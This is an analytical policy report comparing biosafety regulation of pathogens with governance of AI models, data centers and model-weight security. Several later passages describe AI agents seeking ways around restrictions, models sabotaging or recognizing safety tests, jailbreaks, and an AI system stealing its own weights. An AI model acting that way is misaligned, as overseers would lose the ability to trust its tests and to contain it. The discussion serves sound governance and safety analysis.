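FTAC-Bio began its answer to the second question by rejecting the usual contrast between lists and risk assessment. Officials choose select agents for the risk they pose, just as the BMBL and the NIH Guidelines match precautions to risk. Unlike those two documents, the select agent rules bind everyone by law.

The case for a list depends on security, and it runs as follows:

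1. Safety precautions can follow a local assessment. The people in the laboratory know what they are doing with an organism and can change the precautions when the work changes.
2. Some security measures can work in the same way. If a team makes a dangerous new virus, it can lock the freezer and restrict the room that day.
3. Background checks cannot, because the government has to finish them before a person gets access. Officials must therefore know in advance who needs one.
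4. A list answers that question, since it limits the checks to people who handle named agents at registered institutions. Without some such criterion, the government would have to vet everyone who might encounter or engineer a hazardous organism.

The committee thought that vetting on this scale would cost too much, intrude on civil liberties and discourage necessary research. It knew of no approach that kept the basic security features of the select agent rules without a list. It also valued a list's "unmatched clarity" about who is responsible for what. Federal officials cannot judge the daily risks of every laboratory, so a system without a list would leave most decisions to the institutions.

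The figures support the committee's point about scale. The program vets about 9,000 people, but hospital laboratories routinely find listed agents in patients' samples. Vetting everyone who might encounter one would mean vetting a large share of the country's hospital laboratory staff.

But the argument shows only that background checks need a definite criterion, and a list of pathogens is not the only one. The government could instead vet everyone who enters a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory. Officials could identify these people in advance just as easily, and the checks would cover scientists who alter unlisted viruses there. However, hospital staff who grow tuberculosis bacteria would need clearance, while someone with a stock of the poison ricin might not. An institution could also avoid the checks by deciding that BSL-2 was enough for its work. A list is probably the better criterion for vetting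 because of these practical drawbacks, not because the alternative is impossible.

The committee gave the checks a lot of weight, but it is unclear how much they achieve. The program must decide roughly 3,000 cases a year, and its 18 refusals in 2024 were about 0.6 percent of that number. The checks may also deter some people from applying, but nobody can count them.

FTAC-Bio noted that chemical plants, nuclear operators and airlines had moved from generic rules to flexible risk management and had since had fewer and less severe accidents. This is some evidence for local assessment in biosafety, although other things may have improved at the same time. It is little evidence about how to prevent theft or sabotage, which is the purpose of the pathogen list.

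The most serious objection came from the committee itself, which warned that a growing part of the danger would come from people able to alter or synthesize unlisted organisms until they were as harmful as listed ones. These people would never need to handle a select agent, so they would never have a background check. The committee expected the government would have to reconsider the list's value as other defenses, such as rapid development of vaccines and drugs, became more important.

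There is still a case for a list despite that warning, because Ebola virus and anthrax are as dangerous as ever and people can still steal them. But the warning means the list covers a shrinking share of the risk. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could cover some of the rest, but the government's new screening policy applies only to federal grantees, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out.

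### Canada's license

Canada has licensed work with human pathogens nationally since December 2015, under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act. With some exemptions, anyone who produces, holds, uses, stores, transfers, imports or disposes of certain toxins or a human pathogen in Risk Group 2 or above needs a license, regardless of who funds the work.

This is still an artifact rule, because it applies to people who hold a certain kind of thing. But the law defines that thing by how much harm it can do, and the pathogens named in its schedules are only examples, so someone can need a license for an organism that the schedules don't name. The Boston hybrid would presumably have required one, since Canada puts the original SARS virus in Risk Group 3. Purchased cultures of organisms much more ordinary than Ebola virus would have been enough to give an inspector authority over a warehouse like Reedley's.

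A license holder has to follow the Canadian Biosafety Standard, a single national standard for handling and storing pathogens, and any conditions attached to the license. Higher risk groups and some types of work bring stricter requirements. The holder names a biological safety officer to oversee the work and must report exposures. The Canadian accident figures come from these reports.

Canada applies extra duties to a short list of "security sensitive biological agents", which consists of some Risk Group 3 and 4 pathogens and some toxins that could serve as weapons. Everyone with access to them needs a security clearance, which the regulator grants or refuses with help from the national police and the intelligence service. The list resembles the American one but is part of a much wider rule.

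The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosecurity Program Annual Report* (2020) covers the year to March 2018, early in the system's operation. There were 979 licenses, nearly half of them held by companies, which American funding rules often don't cover. The number of inspections depended heavily on the risk group.

| License | Number, March 2018 | Inspection target | Inspected in 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
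| Risk Group 2 | 913 | 2% of licenses a year | 45 (5%) |
| Risk Group 3 | 62 | Once per license term, typically three years | 28 (46%) |
| Risk Group 4 | 2 | Every year | 2 (100%) |
| Security-sensitive toxins | 2 | Once per license term | Not given |

At a rate of 5 percent of laboratories a year, inspectors would visit a typical Risk Group 2 laboratory about once in 20 years. They choose these sites by risk, so they would visit some sooner and others perhaps never. For most holders, the license mainly means that the government knows they exist, has told them the rules and can act against them. That is much less oversight than American select agent laboratories get, but more than most American laboratories get from any regulator.

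Inspectors found 481 failures to meet the biosafety standard and 14 breaches of the law or its regulations. Three laboratories had major problems, and all fixed them by the deadline. At Risk Group 2 sites, the most common problems were in managing the biosafety program, mostly failing to regularly assess what training people needed. At Risk Group 3 sites, the most common problems were in record-keeping, and more than half of these involved the inventory, such as not recording where a pathogen was. Because the record-keeping checks cover pathogens that are not on any security list, they address the forgotten vials that the American list misses.

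The regulator had 71 staff and a budget of 9.2 million Canadian dollars, or about 9,400 dollars for each license, not counting what laboratories spent on complying. It issued every Risk Group 2 license within its target of 80 working days and took 17 on average, although most applications were for changes to existing licenses.

The security clearances were much slower. The agency processed only 29 applications that year and issued 45 percent of clearances within 80 working days, against a target of 80 percent. The target excluded applications with any adverse information, so even straightforward cases were often late. The agency blamed administrative problems, which it may since have fixed. Still, a government that struggled with 29 clearances could not have vetted the staff of 979 license holders, which is the best practical support for FTAC-Bio's argument that vetting has to stay narrow.

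Britain also has broad safety rules. The Government Accountability Office reported in *High-Containment Laboratories*, testimony based on a 2017 review, that regulators in Britain and Canada focus on safety and oversee all potentially hazardous pathogens and activities. But Britain has a security list too, under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. Anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin must notify the government, and the police can ask who has access to it.

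The auditors also criticized the American program for letting some agencies oversee their own laboratories. Britain had a similar problem at Pirbright, where the department that licensed the site was also a major customer. A broader trigger for regulation does not remove this conflict of interest.

### Rules triggered by the experiment

A third kind of trigger is what the scientist plans to do. The select agent program's restricted experiments work this way, but only for a few agents and toxins. Since 2012 the US government has also applied special review to some federally funded biology research whose results could help someone cause harm or whose altered organisms could be dangerous if they escaped.

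The White House policy of May 2024 combined two tests. A project needed special review if it used a covered pathogen and scientists could reasonably expect one of a set of dangerous results, such as making the pathogen spread more easily. Researchers and their institution had to weigh the risks and benefits, write a plan to reduce the risks, and get approval from NIH before starting. COGR, an association of research universities, told its members to expect many more projects to check.

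That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The order called for a new policy within 120 days. In the meantime NIH stopped accepting applications for such research and required everyone it funded to search their projects for it, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. NIH suspended domestic projects that met the definition, and ended its support for those run by foreign institutions in countries of concern or without adequate oversight. The new policy was due in early September 2025 but came out on July 20, 2026.

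The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is explicitly a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. It applies to any organism or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment. It bans federal funding for an experiment that meets two conditions. The first is that the experiment seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

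- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

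The other condition is that the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". An experiment that only might meet the definition can go ahead with federal money after outside review.

The scientist first judges whether the policy covers the work and attests to the answer in writing. If the work might be covered, the scientist and a review committee at the institution assess its risks and benefits and send the proposal to the funding agency. A single new federal body, independent of the agency, then makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. That body can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose scientists attested that the policy did not apply. A scientist or institution that breaks the policy can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

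This arrangement partly addresses FTAC-Bio's worry that a risk-based system would leave everything to the institutions, because difficult cases go to a central body. The policy leaves the select agent rules unchanged, so the list still determines who needs an FBI background check, as the committee thought it had to.

Scientists mainly complain that the definition is vague. The health department's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), calls the definition a "single, clear standard". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told reporters that it might prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought the definition was meant to frighten people away from infectious disease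 research in general.

Lipsitch's criticism seems right. Several of the seven outcomes are common in ordinary microbiology. For example, scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test a drug, and this changes which species the virus infects. Whether such a project is banned, reviewed or left alone depends almost entirely on its possible consequences for society, which can include trade losses and the spread of dangerous information. Under a note to the definition, reviewers should weigh these consequences against the benefits for medicine. Two careful people could easily disagree about the answer, which they could look up if the rule used a list.

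The pause has already shown how wide such a definition can be. About 40 projects were on hold, roughly half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to treatment. The pause also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen, Huxiu reported.

The policy also changes scientists' incentives. Biosafety levels give them a reason to understate a project's risk. Under the new policy, an applicant who wrongly attests that a project is safe could lose five years of funding, so a cautious applicant will overstate the risk or choose another subject. The audits encourage the same caution. This may be justified to prevent a pandemic, but it will also hinder some research that carries no such risk.

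The new policy would have had a modest effect on the Boston hybrid. Putting omicron's spike on an older strain could plausibly have weakened existing immunity, so the university would have had to consider whether the policy covered the project. But Boston University funded the work itself. An institution that takes federal money must now report such privately funded experiments to its main funder every year, but it does not have to stop them. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that a ban that applied to everyone would need an act of Congress.

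| Rule | Trigger | Who first decides whether it applies | Private work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent rules | Holding a listed agent | The government, by listing it | Covered |
| Canadian license | Holding a human pathogen in Risk Group 2 or above | The holder, guided by official risk groups | Covered |
| US policy of July 2026 | An experiment likely to have a listed outcome and serious consequences | The scientist | At most a duty to report |

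The new policy was not yet operating in early December 2026. It called for the review body within 90 days (by October 18) and guidance to institutions within 120 days (by November 17), though another passage gives agencies 180 days (until January 16, 2027) to issue their guidance. NIH does not appear to have published its guidance yet. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension of flagged projects will end only when both the guidance and the review body are in place.

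## What in AI corresponds to the laboratory and the pathogen?

The closest thing in AI to a pathogen is a trained model's weights, which people can store, guard, steal or send to a colleague. The laboratory has no equally clear counterpart. A data center resembles one in having an address and an owner, but for preventing theft of the weights, the developer's internal network is a closer match than any single building. Staff reach the model through that network, which may run across rented machines in several data centers.

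| Biology | Nearest counterpart in AI | What carries over | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Model weights | Someone holds it and can guard or lose it | Exact copies cost almost nothing, and a new model's abilities are uncertain |
| Laboratory | Data center or company network | Locks, access lists and logs limit who gets in | A data center has many tenants, and most of a model's users are outside |
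| Growing a culture | Training | The work itself produces something dangerous | A culture yields more of a known organism, while training yields something new |
| Transfer to another laboratory | Sending weights, or publishing them for download | A sender can check a named recipient | Nobody checks the recipients of a public download or can recall their copies |
| Weakened strain | Model with safeguards | Lower risk can justify lighter rules | The dangerous ability usually remains |
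| Escape | Theft, a leak or an unauthorized action by the model | Harm gets past a barrier | The original stays in place, and a model may act toward a goal |

### Copying and recall

Copying a model's weights takes only a file transfer, and every copy matches the original exactly. The largest version of Llama 3.1, at 810 gigabytes, would take about eleven minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. Bacteria also copy themselves, but growing a stolen culture takes skill, equipment and time, and the culture can die or mutate.

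The select agent program approves a couple of hundred shipments a year. A company that serves a model to the public loads its weights onto new machines all the time, so a regulator could not approve each copy. But a regulator could approve each new holder of the weights, which is the part of the biological rule that matters for security.

Recall is a bigger problem. After Dugway's mistake, investigators could trace the anthrax samples to nearly 200 laboratories. A developer that publishes weights has no complete list of who holds them, because anyone who downloads a copy can pass it on. A rule on weights therefore has to work before publication to be of much use, whereas a pathogen list can still help after a sample has gone astray.

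Model weights are less dangerous than a virus in one respect, because they do nothing until somebody runs them on enough computing power, which for the largest models means expensive specialized chips. A broken vial of smallpox in a railway station could start an epidemic without any equipment.

### What a new model can do

Training an AI model produces something new, and the developer learns what it can do by testing it. This makes training less like growing a known pathogen, such as plague bacteria, and more like the experiments that the US policy of July 2026 tries to control, where the rule depends on a result that nobody has seen yet. A regulator who wants to act before training has to rely on a forecast or on something measurable in advance, such as the amount of computation.

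Testing afterward gives an incomplete answer, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt or more attempts. In an October 2024 review included on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its early tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. It also dropped a rule requiring a fixed safety margin between a model's tested abilities and the dangerous level, because its methods could not predict that margin with confidence.

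Biologists face the same limit. The National Research Council committee that rejected classifying pathogens by predicted danger thought such predictions might be decades, or even more than a century, away. Anderson-Samways and Acharya explicitly draw the parallel with future AI models.

A model's abilities can also grow after training. Developers connect it to search engines, laboratory software or a computer on which it can run code, and they or others can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrow subject. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for comprehensive retesting after six months of such improvements, even without a larger training run. Tools are to a model roughly what a procedure is to an organism. Biosafety officers, for example, judge HIV in a blood sample differently from HIV in an industrial tank. But a laboratory chooses its procedures, whereas a developer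 cannot foresee all the tools that its customers will attach.

### Users, tenants and safeguards

A high-containment laboratory is designed to keep pathogens inside. A data center running a commercial model serves millions of people who never enter the building or hold the weights. One of them could get the model's help in making a weapon without any breach of the data center's security.

In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third level of security had to withstand. The company explained in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards, than through stolen weights. By contrast, the select agent program requires laboratories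 that hold its most dangerous agents to keep watching their own staff.

A DNA supplier is a better comparison for this part of the business, because it sells to outsiders and can check both the customer and the order. AI companies similarly use classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Both kinds of screening can fail when somebody disguises the request, as the Microsoft team did with its redesigned proteins.

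A weakened strain has lost its dangerous traits for good, but a model trained to refuse certain questions usually still has the knowledge, and anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. Classifiers run outside the model, so someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. Removing dangerous material before training is closer to weakening a strain, though the model may still gain some of the dangerous ability from other material or from its tools.

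The same weights can be fairly safe on the developer's servers and dangerous on somebody else's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse a system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. He has an interest in that view, since it favors careful developers over limits on the technology. His argument is right about a model that stays on the company's servers, but much weaker once the weights are public.

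The other difficulty is that a cloud data center has tenants, and its operator normally cannot see into their work. In a BSL-3 laboratory, the biosafety committee can review each project and knows who is doing it. A large data center may hold a bank's records, a film studio's rendering and an AI company's training run, and holding the whole building to the standard of its riskiest tenant would burden the others needlessly. Regulators could instead cover a particular group of machines, as a select agent certificate covers named rooms and activities. But a customer can move a job to another group of machines, or another country, far more easily than a scientist can move a freezer of pathogens.

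### Theft, leaks and models that act

A laboratory can discover the theft of a whole vial because the vial is missing from the freezer. A thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place, so a company has to detect the copying itself. The measures Anthropic planned in 2024 included requiring a colleague's approval before anyone could access the weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

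The large size of model files also helps protect them from theft. Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the latest rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, writes in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that much of the company's later security work went into limiting how fast data can leave its network. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than nine days to extract a model of 810 gigabytes. This limit is the closest equivalent in AI to the inward airflow of a BSL-3 room, because it works even if nobody notices the thief. It would not stop someone from walking out with a drive or stealing a small file, such as valuable training code.

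The comparison fails most seriously when the model itself causes the breach. Foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright through cracked drains without searching for the cracks, but an AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, can search for a way out. An agent told to finish a job may look for a way around a restriction that blocks it, even if it doesn't want freedom in any human sense. It can also do damage through its network connection while its weights stay where they belong.

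Unlike a pathogen, which cannot interfere with the test that shows whether it is dead, an AI system might interfere with tests of its safety. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models might be better at acting covertly, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes. Either would make a clean test result less reassuring.

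For this risk, the closest biological measure is the vetting and monitoring of laboratory staff, followed by containment. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behavior by insiders, whom it describes as "humans as well as AI systems themselves". A model inside an AI company corresponds to both the pathogen and a staff member with access to it.

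### What became of AI Safety Levels

Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on biosafety levels, in September 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program, ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model's level depended on what it could do, but the duties fell on the company, which had to test the model, secure its weights and guard against misuse, and had to pause if it could not do so in time.

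Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) originally used one number for both a model and its safeguards, whereas biologists rate organisms and laboratories separately. An "ASL-3 model" resembled a Risk Group 3 organism, while "ASL-3 measures" resembled a BSL-3 laboratory. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, using "capability threshold" to describe the model and ASL only for a group of safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

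Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 because, Karnofsky writes, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A biosafety officer assessing an unfamiliar organism faces similar uncertainty but can compare the organism with its relatives.

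Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It kept the name ASL-3 for protections already in place, which it promises to maintain or improve, but dropped the higher levels and the implied promise to pause. Its policy page, updated on December 2, still listed Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

The company's main reason was competition. If it stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also concluded that listing the controls for future models in advance was "overly rigid". Karnofsky adds that such lists make sense only when the measures are well understood, and he thinks those for ASL-3 are moderately so. The higher levels seemed to require defenses against state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to build those in time without slowing the company drastically, perhaps for years.

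Anthropic also had an incentive problem, much like the one that tempts scientists to judge that BSL-2 is enough. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly measures or a pause. Anthropic therefore had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one.

In place of the higher levels, Anthropic now recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems will not cause catastrophe. Karnofsky compares this to the way drug companies make their case to the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic does not promise to meet the recommendations alone, but it does promise to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals. One goal was to build a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as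 all the participants in its public reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that this goal was completed in October.

Williams and Freund worried at first that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They later took a more positive view, partly because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to an empty one. Several readers of Karnofsky's post were harsher, and one argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied in the post that the revision had taken a year of hard work, so the old text had not been easy to change. He also credits the old text with making the company much better at resisting jailbreaks.

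The critics have the stronger argument about the pause, since a rule that its author can drop when it becomes expensive will not hold when it matters most. Karnofsky is more persuasive about the lists. BSL-4 is a useful label because engineers know how to build such a laboratory, but Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards. Anthropic now says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers.

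A dispute this autumn over the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research showed how hard the remaining thresholds are to apply. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress in a way likely to lead to further acceleration. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to unpublished company data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

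On November 9 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a model and the other a company's research. Biology offers a partial precedent in the select agent entry for SARS hybrids that nobody had yet made. But that entry covers a product, which a regulator could look for in a freezer. Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast a whole organization progresses, so neither an artifact rule nor a facility rule fits it well.

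### Lessons that others have drawn from biology

Anderson-Samways and Acharya studied the select agent program in 2023 to advise governments on AI. Their main lesson was that a license can cover research and development, not only the sale of a finished product. As evidence, they cite the program's refusal of eight of the 20 restricted experiments that scientists proposed between 2014 and 2021.

A laboratory official said that most industries are dangerous because of what they sell, while in work with pathogens the ingredient is dangerous from the start. Whether AI is similar depends on when a model becomes dangerous. Thieves can take a model before its release and, more speculatively, a model could develop harmful aims during training. The case that AI is similar has become stronger since 2023, because companies now use unreleased models for a good deal of their own research.

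They also recommend combining checklists with case-by-case assessment of the least certain risks, as Canada does. Where nobody can assess a risk well enough, they suggest adding several independent safeguards or slowing development until someone can. They are more guarded about government inspectors. Most select agent inspectors have advanced degrees, but one interviewee complained that some came straight from university and started after five days of training. Governments also find it harder to hire AI specialists than microbiologists.

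Surprise inspections transfer less easily to AI. A survey of some 2,250 violations in the select agent program found that unannounced visits uncovered more high-risk violations than scheduled visits did. In AI, the timing of a visit may matter less, because a developer can train a model to pass any test it knows about, so an inspector might do better to keep the test secret.

Attempts to apply the BMBL to AI have been looser. One suggestion is that a pathogen's infectivity might correspond to a model's ability to copy itself, and the severity of a disease to the harm a model could do. But a weapons recipe from a model that never copies itself could still kill a great many people. Comparing motives is more useful. Laboratory workers follow the manual partly because they would be the first to fall ill. An AI developer's staff face no such immediate danger, so advice alone may influence them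 less.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya acknowledge that some of their lessons do not rest on evidence from the select agent program. Some were proposals that AI experts already favored, for which the program offered a model. This is the usual weakness of arguing from analogy, since a comparison can suggest a rule without giving any evidence that it would work. Someone who compares an AI model to a pathogen will tend to propose a list, someone who compares a company to a laboratory will propose a permit, and someone who compares an agent to an employee will propose monitoring.

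Some lessons from biosafety apply to AI more reliably than others. Outdated pathogen lists and laboratories that underrate their own risks result from how people and institutions behave, so similar problems are likely in AI. Lessons that depend on how microbes behave, such as the value of filters or the rarity of infection after an exposure, have little bearing on software. So the low infection rates in the accident records are no reason to expect that most leaks of model weights would be harmless.

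## What can duties on data centers do?

For just under fifteen months the United States had a facility rule for AI. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster, a group of machines connected to work on a single job. The order also contained an artifact rule, which required reports from companies developing the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The facility rule is still the best example of what a government can ask of a data center and how much it would learn.

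### The order's two triggers

The order's cluster rule applied to machines in a single data center that were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP/s (Federal Register, 2023). The owner had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The model rule applied to training that used more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to report far more than cluster owners did. They had to describe their training plans, who held the weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain.

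A cluster running at the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold would reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in about 12 days. Real training runs stay well below the theoretical maximum because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At one third of the maximum, the run takes about 35 days. The cluster rule therefore covered buildings that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month. A cluster half that size could produce one in about ten weeks. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, although the developer would have had to report the model.

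The trade publication Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the order also did not say which numerical precision to use when measuring a cluster's speed. Chips calculate faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers. Suppose a chip manages 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 60,000 such chips would fall below the threshold if measured at 16-bit precision and above it if measured at 8-bit precision.

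In January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies that it thought were developing such models. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would notify the department of any activity they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds, then answer its questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It had not finished the rule when the order was revoked. It kept the survey answers confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were.

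These were all duties to report. They did not let the government refuse permission for a cluster or stop a training run, whereas under the select agent program it can refuse to register a laboratory.

### What the operator can observe

Registration requires an owner to report the facts it knows best, such as how many chips it has, how they are connected and where they are. It is also hard to evade at this scale. If each chip performs 10^15 FLOP/s, a cluster at the order's threshold needs 100,000 chips. At roughly a kilowatt each, they draw 100 megawatts. Nobody could run such a cluster unnoticed in a warehouse like the one in Reedley, because a power company would have to supply the electricity or the owner would have to build a power station.

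In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that drug approval is possible because regulators can identify the product and the company and can usually tell when somebody is developing a drug. They find that advanced AI fits these conditions poorly, partly because many different parties share in the work. But they also mention dams and nuclear reactors, which are hard to build without complying with the rules. In this respect, a very large data center is more like a reactor than a vial of pathogen in a freezer, and several of the licensing proposals they cite would apply to large data centers.

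With a register of clusters, the government would know where large amounts of computing power are and who owns them, but not what anybody does with them. It would have to ask who is training what, and how good the answer is depends on who owns the data center. A developer that trains in its own data center can answer fully. A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can probably recognize a large training run, because thousands of chips exchange data steadily for weeks, while the load from a public chatbot rises and falls with its users. It normally cannot see the training data, and it has no way to learn what the finished model can do.

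The order told the Commerce Department to require roughly this of cloud companies. They would have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Under the interim definition, a training run counted only if it exceeded 10^26 FLOP and took place on a cluster above the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold. A foreign customer could have avoided being reported by renting half as many chips for twice as long.

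Commerce published its proposal in January 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). A cloud company would have to report the run and the customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). A company that failed to report would break the rule if it knew or should have known about the run, which would give it a reason to check how customers used its machines. The proposal would also have required cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and to make foreign resellers do the same. The identity checks come from a 2021 order about hackers who rented American servers.

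Requiring data centers to identify their customers resembles the check on buyers of pathogens that the House committee wanted after Reedley. It would give investigators a name to start from and would stop careless offenders. But a determined customer can set up a company with a clean record or buy through a reseller who asks few questions.

### Logs, caps and inspections

A regulator could also require operators to keep a log of each customer's computation. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 60 days. From the log, the regulator could calculate that the customer used at most slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. If the chips ran at one third of full speed, the customer used about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the order's threshold for models. Only the customer knows how heavily it used the chips, and whether they were training one model or running a hundred small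 experiments. The regulator could therefore use logs to rule out large runs and check a developer's own report, but not to replace that report.

A cap on computation would be easy for operators to apply, since they already decide which customer gets which chips. It is harder to decide whether the cap should cover each building or each customer. A cap on each building would also restrict weather forecasters and film studios that rent space there. A cap on each customer would tempt people to open several accounts, so it would work only with identity checks.

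The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the order's reporting duties, already lets the government inspect a company's records and premises. Commerce proposed sending companies written questions and did not plan routine visits. Inspectors could usefully count the chips, compare the log with the electricity bill and check who can enter the building, but they could not see what the chips had computed.

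Tenants have good reasons to want this privacy. A bank or a drug company would not rent machines from a cloud provider that read its files for the government. Billing records and usage figures raise less difficulty, since the provider already has them. But some security improvements would leave the operator knowing even less about its tenants' work. Engineers who want to protect weights from thieves are asking for chips that keep a model encrypted even from the host machine, and a cloud customer who used them would also hide its work from the data center's own staff.

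### Security levels for model weights

Of the possible duties on data centers, protecting model weights is the most like biological containment. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a company's defenses should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the defenses should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
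| SL2 | Professional hackers making a modest or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers |

Security levels, like biosafety levels, run from ordinary good practice to extreme measures that few organizations need. A biosafety level sets requirements for a lab, and a well-maintained BSL-3 lab keeps its rating because the tuberculosis bacterium does not get better at escaping. But a security level is defined by the attackers a facility should be able to stop, and attackers improve. Defenses that stopped a criminal group in 2024 may not stop one with the AI tools of 2026, so a regulator who required SL3 would have to keep updating the defenses that SL3 called for.

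SL5 is also hard to turn into building plans. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies and governments, published a first attempt, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

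The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "weight enclaves", groups of machines that hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave must be in one building and run only approved software. A physical limit on how fast data can leave, which Anthropic has also worked on, backs up the other defenses. Larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives. The buildings follow US government standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, including shielding against stray radio signals and double-door entrances that admit one person at a time. Nobody may be alone in the protected areas.

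Biosafety officers would recognize much of this, especially the layers that keep working when people make mistakes. They would also recognize the draft's main weakness, which is that the company's own security chief approves its facilities and the company decides which models need protection. Local biosafety committees have the same conflict of interest, and in this industry SL5 would slow down the most valuable work.

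Thiergart and colleagues write that current commercial AI chips fall short of what SL5 needs, and that designing better ones takes years. They also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. This supports the American committee's reason for keeping the pathogen list, which was that the list made background checks possible. The draft treats an AI system that tries to steal its own weights as a kind of insider, but leaves specific measures against such theft to later versions.

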